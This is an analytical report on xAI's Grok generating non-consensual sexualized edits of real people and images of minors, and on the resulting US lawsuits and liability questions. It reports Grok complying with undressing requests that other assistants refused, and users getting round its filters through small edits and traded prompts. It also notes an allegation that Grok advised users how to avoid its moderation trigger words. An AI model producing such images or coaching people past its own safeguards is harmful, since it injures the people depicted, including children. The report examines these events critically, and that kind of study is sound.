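When xAI put image generation through Grok's account behind a paywall, it withdrew the feature from every non-paying user at once, so it could have done the same for paying users while it worked on a repair. Newsday reports that X said limiting the tools to paid accounts would improve accountability. Payment details can help the police identify someone, but only after the picture exists. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes a complaint in which Virginia's lawyers argue that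 the paywall did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable".

xAI certainly gained users. Average daily downloads of the Grok app from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and Musk celebrated its rise in the app store rankings. Inside the company he had been promoting a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. These facts suggest a reason to act slowly but do not prove that it was the reason. French prosecutors suspect a motive of another kind, to raise the value of X.

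The evidence that xAI tolerated these outputs is stronger for Grok's website and app, which it left less restricted after limiting Grok on X. The Post found that Americans could still make revealing images of real people in the app after the January announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that AI Forensics found users switching to the website and Grok Imagine to avoid the limits on X. Reuters then sent xAI detailed questions about its own successful tests, but the company did not address them.

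The record on images of children is more mixed. X said in early January that it was removing illegal material, suspending accounts and working with the police. Reports from xAI and X to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, according to Oregon's complaint. Oregon cites the rise as evidence of weak safeguards, but it also means the companies were detecting and reporting more. The totals do not separate Grok's output from other material on X.

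X removed images less thoroughly than its promises implied. Oregon's justice department says that nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample (about 30 of 101) were still public a week or more after CCDH had identified them. Silverman's account does not make clear whether anyone had reported them to X, so some may have stayed up because nobody at the company had looked at them.

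xAI did take other steps. It advertised new safety jobs, including one for building software to detect abuse and protect children. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who signed the January letter, said he was encouraged by the company's "willingness to meet" and hear concerns, according to Legal Reader. Ten months later, Virginia alleged that xAI had been slow to respond when users openly traded prompts for getting round its limits.

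### xAI's defense

xAI maintains that it built a permissive tool with firm limits and that criminals attacked those limits. Its fullest public account is the statement of 23 November 2026. The company says there that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without their consent have "no place on X or in Grok". It also blames users who circumvented its safeguards, and says that it "acted promptly" when some succeeded. It adds that it keeps testing and adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics, which amounts to saying that no filter can be perfect.

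xAI sued a user in July. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes the company's claim that Grok is "open and truth-seeking" but "not a safe harbor for illegal, harmful, or abusive conduct". In the lawsuit, xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the national center, leading to at least 244 arrests.

Those figures describe a real enforcement effort, but it began after Grok had received the request and, in many cases, made the picture. Plaintiffs in the proposed class action also dispute the quality of that effort. They allege that in the stepfather's case xAI reported only the original photograph and did not respond when the police asked for the thousands of images Grok had made from it.

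#### Rules and circumvention

xAI's rules did forbid much of this material. Since January 2025 its acceptable use policy has banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualization of children. In the July lawsuit, xAI also cites a ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons". Baltimore's complaint quotes the January 2025 policy without that line. It does not quote the policy in full, so xAI may have added the ban after the surge or had it all along. Either way, a rule for users restrains Grok only if xAI builds it into the software. The existence of the rule also makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody expected the abuse.

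Circumvention explains some of the images. Users traded workarounds, and Fontana and colleagues found that by spring many were sexualizing photographs through a series of small edits. Circumvention explains much less of the surge, when short requests in everyday words were enough, and even less of the January test in which Grok complied with most requests from reporters who had said the person pictured did not consent. Other assistants refused those requests. In *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, DiResta and Szóka (2026) write that Grok's edits were far more explicit than those of the average accessible AI model.

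Virginia's investigators allege that Grok's replies included advice to avoid the words that triggered its moderation. If so, xAI's own product supplied some of the workarounds that the company blames on its users, which would further weaken the circumvention defense.

xAI could also point out that a small group of users obtained most of the intimate images that researchers confirmed in the spring. That supports its picture of a few determined abusers, at least for the period after the January restrictions. The surge looks broader, since the images in Bouchaud's late-December sample alone came from about 8,500 users. Even in the spring, the concentration cuts both ways, because repeat users are the easiest for a company to find and suspend.

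#### Promptness and imperfect filters

xAI acted about two weeks after the employee's reply on 1 January, but about seven months after the widely viewed post the previous June. Users were still obtaining sexualized edits in March, and in June IBTimes UK described xAI as still hosting sexualized deepfakes.

No filter is perfect, but that explains only occasional failures. xAI does not say when it introduced the classifiers it now applies to every prompt and finished image. If they were running in early January, they either failed on a very large scale or had settings that allowed revealing edits of real people. If xAI added them later, it launched the editor without a protection it now presents as basic.

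#### Lawful adult fiction

xAI's strongest point concerns adult fiction. In the United States, companies may lawfully offer a good deal of sexual material about invented adults, and a developer that allows it is not thereby inviting abuse. Musk has long objected to what he sees as heavy-handed censorship, and many adults would agree that a chatbot should be able to write or draw what a cinema can show.

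However, allowing such fiction makes the remaining safeguards harder to build. A company that blocks all nudity needs a filter that recognizes nudity, but one that permits it for imaginary adults must also judge whether the person is real and whether she is an adult, and software is much worse at both. Virginia alleges that most major developers avoided this problem by designing their products to prevent users from making any sexualized images. xAI was free to allow them, but doing so carefully would have required more testing and safety staff than its rivals had, and by most accounts xAI had less of both than they did.

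It is therefore plausible that some explicit images got past reasonable safeguards, especially those that took elaborate prompts after xAI had tightened its filters. That explanation does not fit the revealing edits of early January, which are better described as the foreseeable result of xAI launching without adequate safeguards and then tolerating the edits for roughly two weeks.

### Pens, cameras, artists and publishers

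Much of the public argument has relied on comparisons, because each suggests a different person to blame. In early January, an X user known as DogeDesigner wrote that blaming Grok for inappropriate images was like blaming a pen for what someone writes with it. Musk replied that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* reports that X's safety team repeated the warning. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* objects that this argument treats Grok as a neutral tool and puts all the responsibility on its users.

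**A camera** is a somewhat better comparison than a pen, because it produces a realistic picture with little skill. But a camera records what is in front of it, while Grok generates a body that was never in the photograph, and xAI can make Grok refuse. Grok does resemble a camera in that it makes nothing until someone uses it, and nobody sues a camera maker over an indecent photograph. Musk relied on this resemblance when he said that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it*.

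Photo editors also alter existing pictures, and people used them to make sexual fakes long before AI. With a traditional editor, the user paints or pastes in the false parts, which takes time and skill. The maker usually sells the program and never learns what a customer does with it. Grok users typed a sentence, and xAI's computers altered the picture. Because xAI runs the software, every request passes through its systems, and the company says it screens them all. The comparison with photo editors works better for AI models that people download and run on their own machines.

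Grok can be compared to a commissioned artist, who receives a short description, works out the details and can turn the job down. If the picture is illegal, the customer and the artist may both be at fault. Baltimore's lawyers argue along these lines when they say that Grok is the creator of the images and "not merely a passive tool". But an artist understands what the customer wants and decides whether to draw it, while Grok is software and cannot be guilty of anything. Responsibility would have to pass to people at xAI, who set general rules in advance and probably never saw the individual request. The comparison therefore describes how the picture was made much better than it describes what anyone at the company knew.

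**A publisher** decides what to put before the public. This comparison fits the automatic posting of Grok's pictures on X, which set it apart from most rivals. The comparison fails because a newspaper editor reads an article before printing it, whereas nobody at X looked at Grok's replies before they appeared. It also does not apply to pictures that users made in the app and kept to themselves.

In his reply, Musk compares asking Grok for an image to uploading one, as if X were hosting other people's files. But someone who uploads a picture already has it, whereas xAI's software created the pictures here.

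No single comparison covers the whole process. Grok is closest to a commissioned artist when it makes the image and to a publisher when it posts it, and both comparisons leave part of the responsibility with the company. Comparing Grok to a pen or a camera is still useful because it shows that the user is also at fault, which neither the states nor the victims deny.

### What internal documents would settle

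Most of what outsiders know about xAI's decisions comes from former employees, public posts and allegations in lawsuits. xAI's internal records could show which meaning of "design choice" applies to which images.

The plans for the December launch on X would be the most direct evidence of intent. They might show whether anyone proposed carrying over the limit on real photographs and, if so, who rejected it and why. Musk's messages to engineers could also be evidence. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who is suing xAI over images of her and who has a son with Musk, told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think. She is in a custody dispute with him, so the messages themselves would be better evidence than her memory of them.

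The most important records for judging whether xAI could have foreseen these outputs are test results from before the launch and the warnings that X's safety teams reportedly sent. If testers had asked for bikini edits of strangers and Grok had produced them, xAI would have known that it was releasing a tool that made such images. If nobody ran such a test, Oregon's allegation of inadequate testing would be largely correct. The dates and names on the warnings would show whether they reached someone with the power to delay the launch.

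xAI's logs could settle how much of the abuse involved circumvention. They should show what users typed, whether the software rewrote it, which requests Grok refused and how those refusals changed from day to day. A large number of refusals followed by elaborate rewording would support the company. Mostly first-time successes would not. Internal discussion of the paywall would help to show whether xAI saw it as a safety measure, a source of income or both.

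Plaintiffs normally obtain such records through discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. xAI has asked a federal judge in San José to halt the proposed class action while it tries to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A halt would probably delay discovery in that case, but Virginia and Oregon could seek the same records in their own state courts.

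## Who can be made to pay under United States civil law?

No American court appears to have ordered xAI to pay anyone over Grok's images. By late November 2026 the company faced more than a dozen suits from people who say Grok made sexual images of them as adults or as minors, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon have also sued, and MadRobot reports that New Mexico followed on 1 December. Section 230 may be xAI's strongest defense, because it could end a case before anyone examines how the company built or tested Grok.

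### Section 230 and who made the image

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because Prodigy moderated them. Lawmakers worried that such rulings would punish companies for trying to remove bad material. The statute forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a user and a company can both be providers of the same item. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to create.

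The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asks three questions:

- Does the defendant run an online service?
- Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some content?
- Did someone else provide that content?

Section 230 protects the defendant only if the answer to all three questions is yes. xAI and X would have little trouble with the first. The main dispute over Grok is whether someone else provided the pictures.

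Most courts decide whether a company helped to develop unlawful content by asking whether it made a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then filtered listings by the answers. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content, so Section 230 did not protect that part of its service, though it did protect an open comment box where users could write whatever they liked.

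The judges in that case gave an example that fits Grok well. A website operator keeps its protection if it corrects a user's spelling, because the correction has nothing to do with any illegality. But it loses that protection if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

#### Applying the test to Grok

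Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself in a dress, and a stranger replies asking Grok to undress her. xAI's software generates the undressed body, and Grok's account posts the picture.

xAI could argue that the stranger is the one who provided everything unlawful about it. He chose the victim, and he asked for nudity. Grok applies the same process to a request for a different background, so it is a neutral tool like the comment box. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) that a gossip site kept its protection even though its operator selected users' posts for publication and added his own comments. On this view, a company doesn't become the author of a user's wrongdoing by carrying out his instructions automatically.

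The opposing argument is that the picture is unlawful because of the false nude body, which was in neither the photograph nor the request. A written request to undress someone is offensive, but it doesn't show the person nude. Lawyers for Ashley St. Clair, the writer who is suing xAI, make this argument in her complaint: "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI’s own creation" (quoted in The Verge, 2026). The argument would be even stronger if xAI rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, as Jess Asato says the company has admitted in London.

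The argument against protection seems stronger for pictures like this one. A material contribution need not be the only contribution, and it is hard to see how generating the nude body would not count as one. xAI has a better claim to protection when the user supplies more of what makes the picture harmful, for instance by uploading an existing nude picture and asking Grok to sharpen it.

During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-written material, because such material goes beyond selecting or organizing other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that they did not mean it to cover such output. A judge's remarks at a hearing and lawmakers' later explanations do not bind courts.

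No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects xAI from claims over Grok's images. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a federal court in California held that Section 230 protected X when it suspended a user's account, even though X had allegedly used AI to choose the account. That ruling offers xAI little help, because X had used software to decide what to do with a user's material, whereas Grok makes new material.

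X Corp. might have protection that xAI lacks, because it could argue that it only displayed a picture supplied by a separate company's software. The companies' common ownership would weaken that argument, as would X's decision to put an edit button on its users' photographs.

#### Claims about something other than publishing

A plaintiff can also avoid Section 230 by suing over something other than publication. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued the maker of Snapchat after their sons died in a car crash. One of the boys had been using a filter that displayed the car's speed, and the parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the claim concerned Snap's design of its own product and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

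Lawsuits that allege a design flaw do not always succeed, however. In 2025 a federal court in California dismissed a complaint against TikTok and YouTube, then dismissed the revised version. According to the *Order Granting Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*, the companies had invoked Section 230 and the First Amendment, and had argued that the plaintiffs failed to state a valid claim.

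A broken promise is often easier to sue over than a product's design, because a company is the speaker of its own promises. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the makers of an anonymous messaging app had promised to unmask and ban bullies. The Ninth Circuit let claims about that promise continue but rejected claims that the app's anonymous design was defective. This difference helps explain why states suing xAI emphasize what the company said about safety.

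### Design defect, negligence and nuisance

If Section 230 does not bar a claim against xAI, the case can continue, but the plaintiff must still show that xAI did something that makes it legally liable.

#### Two tests for a defective design

A company that sells a defectively designed product can be liable even if it was not careless, a rule lawyers call strict liability. American courts use two main tests for a design defect, and California lets a plaintiff use either.

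Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. A court considers how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would cost, and whether it would make the product less useful. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

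The fair comparison is between Grok as it was and Grok with the safeguard it lacked, so nobody needs to show that image editing is worthless. Users would have lost little if only the person who posted a photograph could request edits to it. In the Reuters test, rival assistants refused requests that Grok accepted, which is evidence that stronger filters were also feasible. xAI's best reply would be that strict filters also block edits people want to make to their own pictures. That objection has some force against a blanket ban on revealing edits, but much less against blocking edits requested by strangers.

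Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way. The test is hard to apply to the typical Grok case because the user got what he asked for. But California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since 1969, when its supreme court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. Julie Yukari, the musician in Rio, assumed that strangers' requests for Grok to digitally strip her to a bikini would not work. A jury might well decide that most people who post photographs would have assumed the same.

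Two obstacles apply to both tests. First, product liability developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Second, strict liability mainly compensates for bodily harm and damaged property, while a person in a fake nude picture usually suffers humiliation, fear or damage to her reputation. Some courts may refuse to compensate her for these harms under strict liability unless she can show a physical or psychiatric injury.

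#### Carelessness about what users will do

A negligence case turns largely on whether the company took reasonable care, for which Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter would cost $1 million and prevent 10,000 images that each cause $1,000 of harm. These are invented numbers, but on them the company would be careless not to install it, because the expected loss is $10 million. Courts rarely have figures this neat. They use the formula mainly as a way of thinking about which precautions were worth taking.

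xAI can say that the user caused the harm by committing a deliberate wrong. A third person's crime sometimes breaks the chain of causation, but usually not when that crime is the very danger that made the defendant careless. A company that leaves out a filter against undressing strangers cannot easily call it unforeseeable that users undressed strangers. The fifteen groups that joined the Consumer Federation of America in calling for an investigation of Grok Imagine in August 2025 gave plaintiffs a dated document to show what xAI could have known.

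#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. Governments have sued opioid makers for public nuisance, with mixed success. A private person who sues must normally show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, which is easy for someone Grok has undressed in a fake image. It is harder to show that xAI violated a right of the public as a whole, because sexual fakes mostly harm the individuals they depict. Nuisance claims still attract plaintiffs because a court can order the defendant to end the nuisance, and St. Clair has included a nuisance claim in her suit.

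### Courts that have treated software design as a ground of liability

The most relevant chatbot case concerns the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as inadequate age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

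In January 2026, before a jury heard Garcia's case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and similar cases from other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no appeals court will review the judge's reasoning, and other courts are free to disagree with it. The case also leaves open how Section 230 applies to chatbots, because Character.AI did not rely on that defense in its motion.

The distinction between design and ideas would be hard to apply to Grok. Putting an edit button on strangers' photographs and leaving out a check for children are both design decisions. The resulting picture is closer to expression, although the First Amendment does not protect every sexual image. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to describe xAI's design decisions in more detail than the content of any one picture.

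In 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health through the design of Instagram and YouTube. The claim was for negligence, because the judge had refused in 2023 to treat social media as a product for strict liability. Meta then asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argued that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms.

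If Meta's argument succeeds, it will be harder to sue over features whose main effect is to deliver other users' posts. xAI would gain less because its own model made the pictures in the Grok cases, while Meta can point to millions of videos and photographs it did not make. But the young woman developed a recognized kind of mental harm over years of use, whereas the women in the Grok suits may never have used the image tool. Their lawyers therefore need a different account of why xAI owed them a duty.

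### Suits by people in the images

The main private suits allege different injuries, and all are still at an early stage. Much of the litigation so far has concerned where the cases should be heard and whether plaintiffs must give their names.

#### Ashley St. Clair

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She says Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked and in other sexual contexts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she also says xAI failed to remove the pictures after she asked it to, both publicly and privately. If she can prove she made those requests, xAI could not say it was unaware of the images. She is suing for public nuisance and also claims that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed".

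The case soon moved from state to federal court. The judge there denied St. Clair an immediate restraining order but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant one later, according to *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge also asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas, where xAI's terms of service require users to sue.

xAI has meanwhile sued St. Clair in Texas. In a filing described in Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*, it says she broke those terms by suing in New York. St. Clair calls this "jurisdictional bullying", as quoted in Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. A company may enforce a valid agreement about where to sue, but the claim is an uncomfortable one here because it seeks to hold a person liable for complaining in the wrong court about sexual images of herself.

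By July the New York judge had ordered the transfer to Texas and refused to put it on hold. St. Clair had asked a federal appeals court to step in, but the judge thought she was unlikely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). St. Clair could lose the benefit of New York law, because when a court transfers a case under an agreement about where to sue, the new court applies its own rules for choosing which state's law governs.

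#### The women's class action

A South Carolina woman, known in court as Jane Doe, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version of it showing her in a revealing bikini, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026). She sued in San José on 23 January on behalf of herself and others in the same position. Four plaintiffs now lead the case.

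The caption of her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) names only two xAI companies as defendants, not X Corp. This keeps the focus on the business that made the picture, which has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than X Corp. Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* lists the case in a roundup of defamation disputes. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and a realistic picture can imply one. xAI could argue, as it has in London, that sensible viewers knew the image was fake, especially when Grok had posted it in reply to a visible request. That defense is weaker once someone copies the picture and shares it without that context.

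The women have won both procedural rulings reported so far. xAI wanted them to use their real names and said they had not shown that they needed pseudonyms to protect their privacy. In July the judge found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable and let them stay anonymous, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The ruling matters beyond this case because people are less likely to sue over sexual images if suing permanently links their names to the images.

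In September the same court refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The ruling removes one obstacle to discovery of xAI's internal records. The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. xAI will probably object that each woman's picture, request and injury were different. The plaintiff's lawyers can reply that the tool's design was the same for everyone.

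#### The Tennessee teenagers

Three plaintiffs from Tennessee, two of them still minors, sued xAI in the same federal district on 16 March (*Class Action Complaint*, 2026). Abusers had turned real photographs of them into sexual images. Harrison Dupré writes that they used one girl's yearbook and homecoming pictures. The plaintiffs say that offenders trade such files online, so the harm will continue no matter how quickly xAI fixes its software.

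Their case relies more on federal child abuse laws than the women's does. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* lists claims that xAI itself produced, distributed and possessed CSAM. The plaintiffs also say the company benefited from trafficking, violated their right to control the commercial use of their likenesses, competed unfairly under California law and is strictly liable. They want to represent potentially thousands of children across the country whose real photographs Grok altered.

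Plaintiffs who bring CSAM claims can seek substantial damages, but they must prove what the company knew. Federal law generally punishes people who knowingly make or distribute such material, and it is difficult to show that anyone at xAI knew about a particular image that Grok generated automatically. The plaintiffs would have to rely on the company's broader knowledge, for example that Grok was regularly producing such images. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal prosecutions, but courts have generally not extended that exception to victims who sue for damages under the same criminal laws. The plaintiffs therefore still need to show that xAI helped create the images.

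The trafficking claim faces a similar problem. In 2018 Congress exempted some trafficking suits from Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit applies the exemption only when the website's own conduct amounts to sex trafficking. Making money from a permissive image tool is probably not enough.

Some of the images may have come from other companies' apps. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), says the suit also covers xAI's licensing of its model to third-party apps. There, xAI would be more like a component supplier and could blame the app's maker for the missing filter. The plaintiffs would answer that xAI could have kept safeguards in the model it licensed or refused to supply apps of that kind.

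The lawyers later added two plaintiffs whose family photographs Grok had allegedly turned into CSAM, and accused xAI of obstructing a police investigation. They also sued Stability AI, which released the Stable Diffusion image models for anyone to download. In a statement on the revised complaint, Lieff Cabraser alleges that the company trained its models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that others then used them in nudification apps. Stability AI's role is more remote than xAI's because it no longer controls the models that people have downloaded, so the claim must concern how it trained the models and whether it should have released them.

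#### The claim that xAI trained Grok on abuse images

In August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI in a federal court in California. She says Grok used existing images of her abuse to make new ones. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which helps find and remove such material, identified her in the AI-generated images, according to Citizen Digital's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*. She also alleges that xAI uses Grok's abusive output to train Grok further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

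No court has tested either allegation. A model can generate CSAM without having trained on any. A recognizable likeness of a particular victim is stronger evidence of such training, because a model is unlikely to invent a real person's face by chance, but a user could have uploaded an old picture and asked Grok to alter it. The organization's identification establishes who is in the new images but does not by itself show how Grok obtained her likeness. xAI's training data and upload records could show that.

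If xAI did train on the images, Section 230 would probably not help it much. Collecting and copying files to build a model is xAI's own conduct, and a claim over that conduct does not treat the company as the publisher of anything a user posted.

The suit seeks damages under Masha's Law, which entitles victims of certain federal child abuse image crimes to at least $150,000 per violation. The guaranteed minimum matters because the harm that one more image does to someone is almost impossible to price. It also makes a class action very expensive to lose. If a court approved a class of 1,000 victims with one violation each, xAI would owe at least

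1,000 × $150,000 = $150 million

The survivor also wants the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds. Deleting files from a dataset is fairly simple, but a model already trained on them might need retraining, which would cost far more.

### xAI's suits against its own users

xAI has tried to put the blame on users by suing them. After its July case against the South Carolina man, it also sued a user in Arkansas. Claims Journal counts at least two such suits, both alleging that people misused Grok to create CSAM.

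These cases are unlikely to earn xAI much money, since few individuals could pay a large judgment. They may be more useful in supporting its defense in other lawsuits. Many states let a jury divide responsibility among everyone at fault, including people who are not defendants. In a California negligence case, a defendant pays only its own share of the damages for emotional distress. Suppose a jury awards a woman $1 million for distress and decides that the user was 80% at fault and xAI 20%. xAI would owe her $200,000. She would have to collect the other $800,000 from the user, if she could find him and he had the money.

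A person who deliberately makes sexual images of a child deserves more blame than almost anyone else involved, so the argument is fair in principle. But that person's guilt doesn't show that xAI took reasonable care. Both can be at fault for the same picture, and a jury could assign xAI a larger share of the fault if a plain request had been enough to produce it.

The suits also carry risks for xAI. To prove its claims, the company has to acknowledge that Grok generated CSAM, and it may have to explain what its safeguards were and how the user got round them. Lawyers for the people in the images would also want that information. If xAI can trace abusive requests to one person well enough to sue him, plaintiffs can ask why it did not stop him earlier.

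xAI's reliance on its terms of service has a further weakness. On 13 August a federal judge in San José refused to send a separate privacy case, *Skaggs v. X.AI*, to Texas. PPC Land reports her finding that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen had made the terms conspicuous enough to form a contract with the plaintiff. A user whom xAI sues for breaking the terms could make the same argument, as could St. Clair if she signed up in a similar way. The ruling depends on what that plaintiff saw on his screen, so it does not free every Grok user from the terms. People who appear in the images but never used Grok have no contract with it to break.

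### States and cities

Public authorities can argue that xAI misled the public and ask for penalties, even if no victim comes forward and no particular picture is traced to an injury. They also don't have to divide fault between xAI and a user, because the penalty is for what the company itself did.

#### Investigations and the joint letter

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in mid-January. According to MLex's *X Corp.'s Grok under investigation by California AG* (2026), he said that X seemed to be facilitating the large-scale production of deepfakes used to harass people online. In November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue xAI, so California had not yet done so.

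Later in January, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter. The D.C. Attorney General's Office listed signatories from states as politically different as New York and Idaho, and from several territories. They wanted the company to delete the non-consensual intimate images it had already produced, act against users who had made illegal ones, and let people control whether Grok could edit their posts. They acknowledged that xAI's restrictions seemed to have reduced the number of images, but demanded proof that the restrictions would last. In a passage quoted by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, they also wrote that the ability to make such images was apparently "a feature, not a bug".

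The letter imposes no obligations, but after receiving it, xAI could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem. That evidence of knowledge matters in Virginia and Oregon, where the largest penalties depend on willful violations.

#### Baltimore

Baltimore sued xAI on 24 March under the city's own consumer protection ordinance. It seeks civil penalties, a court order and a jury trial. Its lawyers say Baltimore, with about 568,000 people, is the largest city to sue the company over deepfakes. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the city mainly claims xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people.

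xAI could point to its other marketing. It advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other systems reject, and a company that sells a product as permissive has arguably warned people about it. That defense works better against someone who chose to use Grok than against someone who only posted a photograph on X. A willingness to answer rude questions also tells the public nothing about editing pictures of strangers.

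#### Virginia and Oregon

Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits against SpaceX, X Corp. and the two xAI companies in their state courts on 23 November 2026. Both attorneys general accuse the companies of misleading people about their safeguards, but the claims are not identical.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about safeguards | Yes, including how well the companies enforced them | Yes |
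| Hiding risks | Intentional concealment | Failure to disclose known, significant defects on delivery |
| Unsafe release as a violation in itself | No separate claim | Yes, as an unconscionable practice |
| Money sought | Penalties, restitution for consumers, return of gains | Penalties, return of gains |
| Maximum penalty for each willful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Popular AI describes these differences in the two complaints. Oregon's unconscionability claim is broader because it could succeed even if every safety statement was true. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says in Duncan (2026), *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". This accusation comes close to a claim of defective design, so xAI is more likely to raise Section 230 against it. The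 states' claims about false promises are safer from that defense, for the reason the Ninth Circuit gave in the *Yolo* case.

A specific promise is easier to prove false than a vague one. Oregon cites X's statement that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, but a court might consider that too vague to mislead anyone, because it can be read as a policy and not a guarantee that no image will ever appear. X's announcement on 14 January was much more specific, describing technical measures already in place against revealing edits of real people. CBS News got such edits from the tool on X twelve days later. Virginia argues that X's January statements about its changes were "false, deceptive or misleading", as OPB quotes the complaint. The CBS result is useful evidence for the state, although xAI can say that the measures existed and sometimes failed.

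To show that xAI knew about the defects, Oregon relies partly on the company's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Silverman writes that xAI submitted more than 135,000 from 2025 onwards. The law requires such reports, but they make it hard for xAI to deny knowing that people were using its products in the ways it reported.

#### What the penalties could come to

The most a court could impose for willful violations is a simple product:

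maximum penalty = number of willful violations × maximum for each

If each state proved 10,000 willful violations, the totals would be

- Virginia: 10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million
- Oregon: 10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million

The number of violations therefore affects the calculation most, but neither complaint specifies it. Virginia plans to prove the number at trial, while Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement, omission and unconscionable tactic separately. The resulting count depends on whether one statement seen by many people is one violation or many.

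| How a court might count | Violations | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten public statements, once each | 10 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Ten statements, each seen by 1,000 residents | 10,000 | $25 million | $250 million |
| Ten statements, each seen by 100,000 residents | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

The audience sizes in the table are hypothetical, but large audiences are possible. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, refers to "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", according to his office. The bottom row is still unrealistic because judges can impose less than the maximum, the Constitution forbids grossly excessive fines, and the states would have to show that each violation was willful.

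Oregon has shown it is willing to seek very large sums. A week earlier, it had announced a $2.035 billion action against OpenAI (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Reaching that total at $25,000 per violation would take 81,400 violations. Oregon has not yet named a figure in the Grok case.

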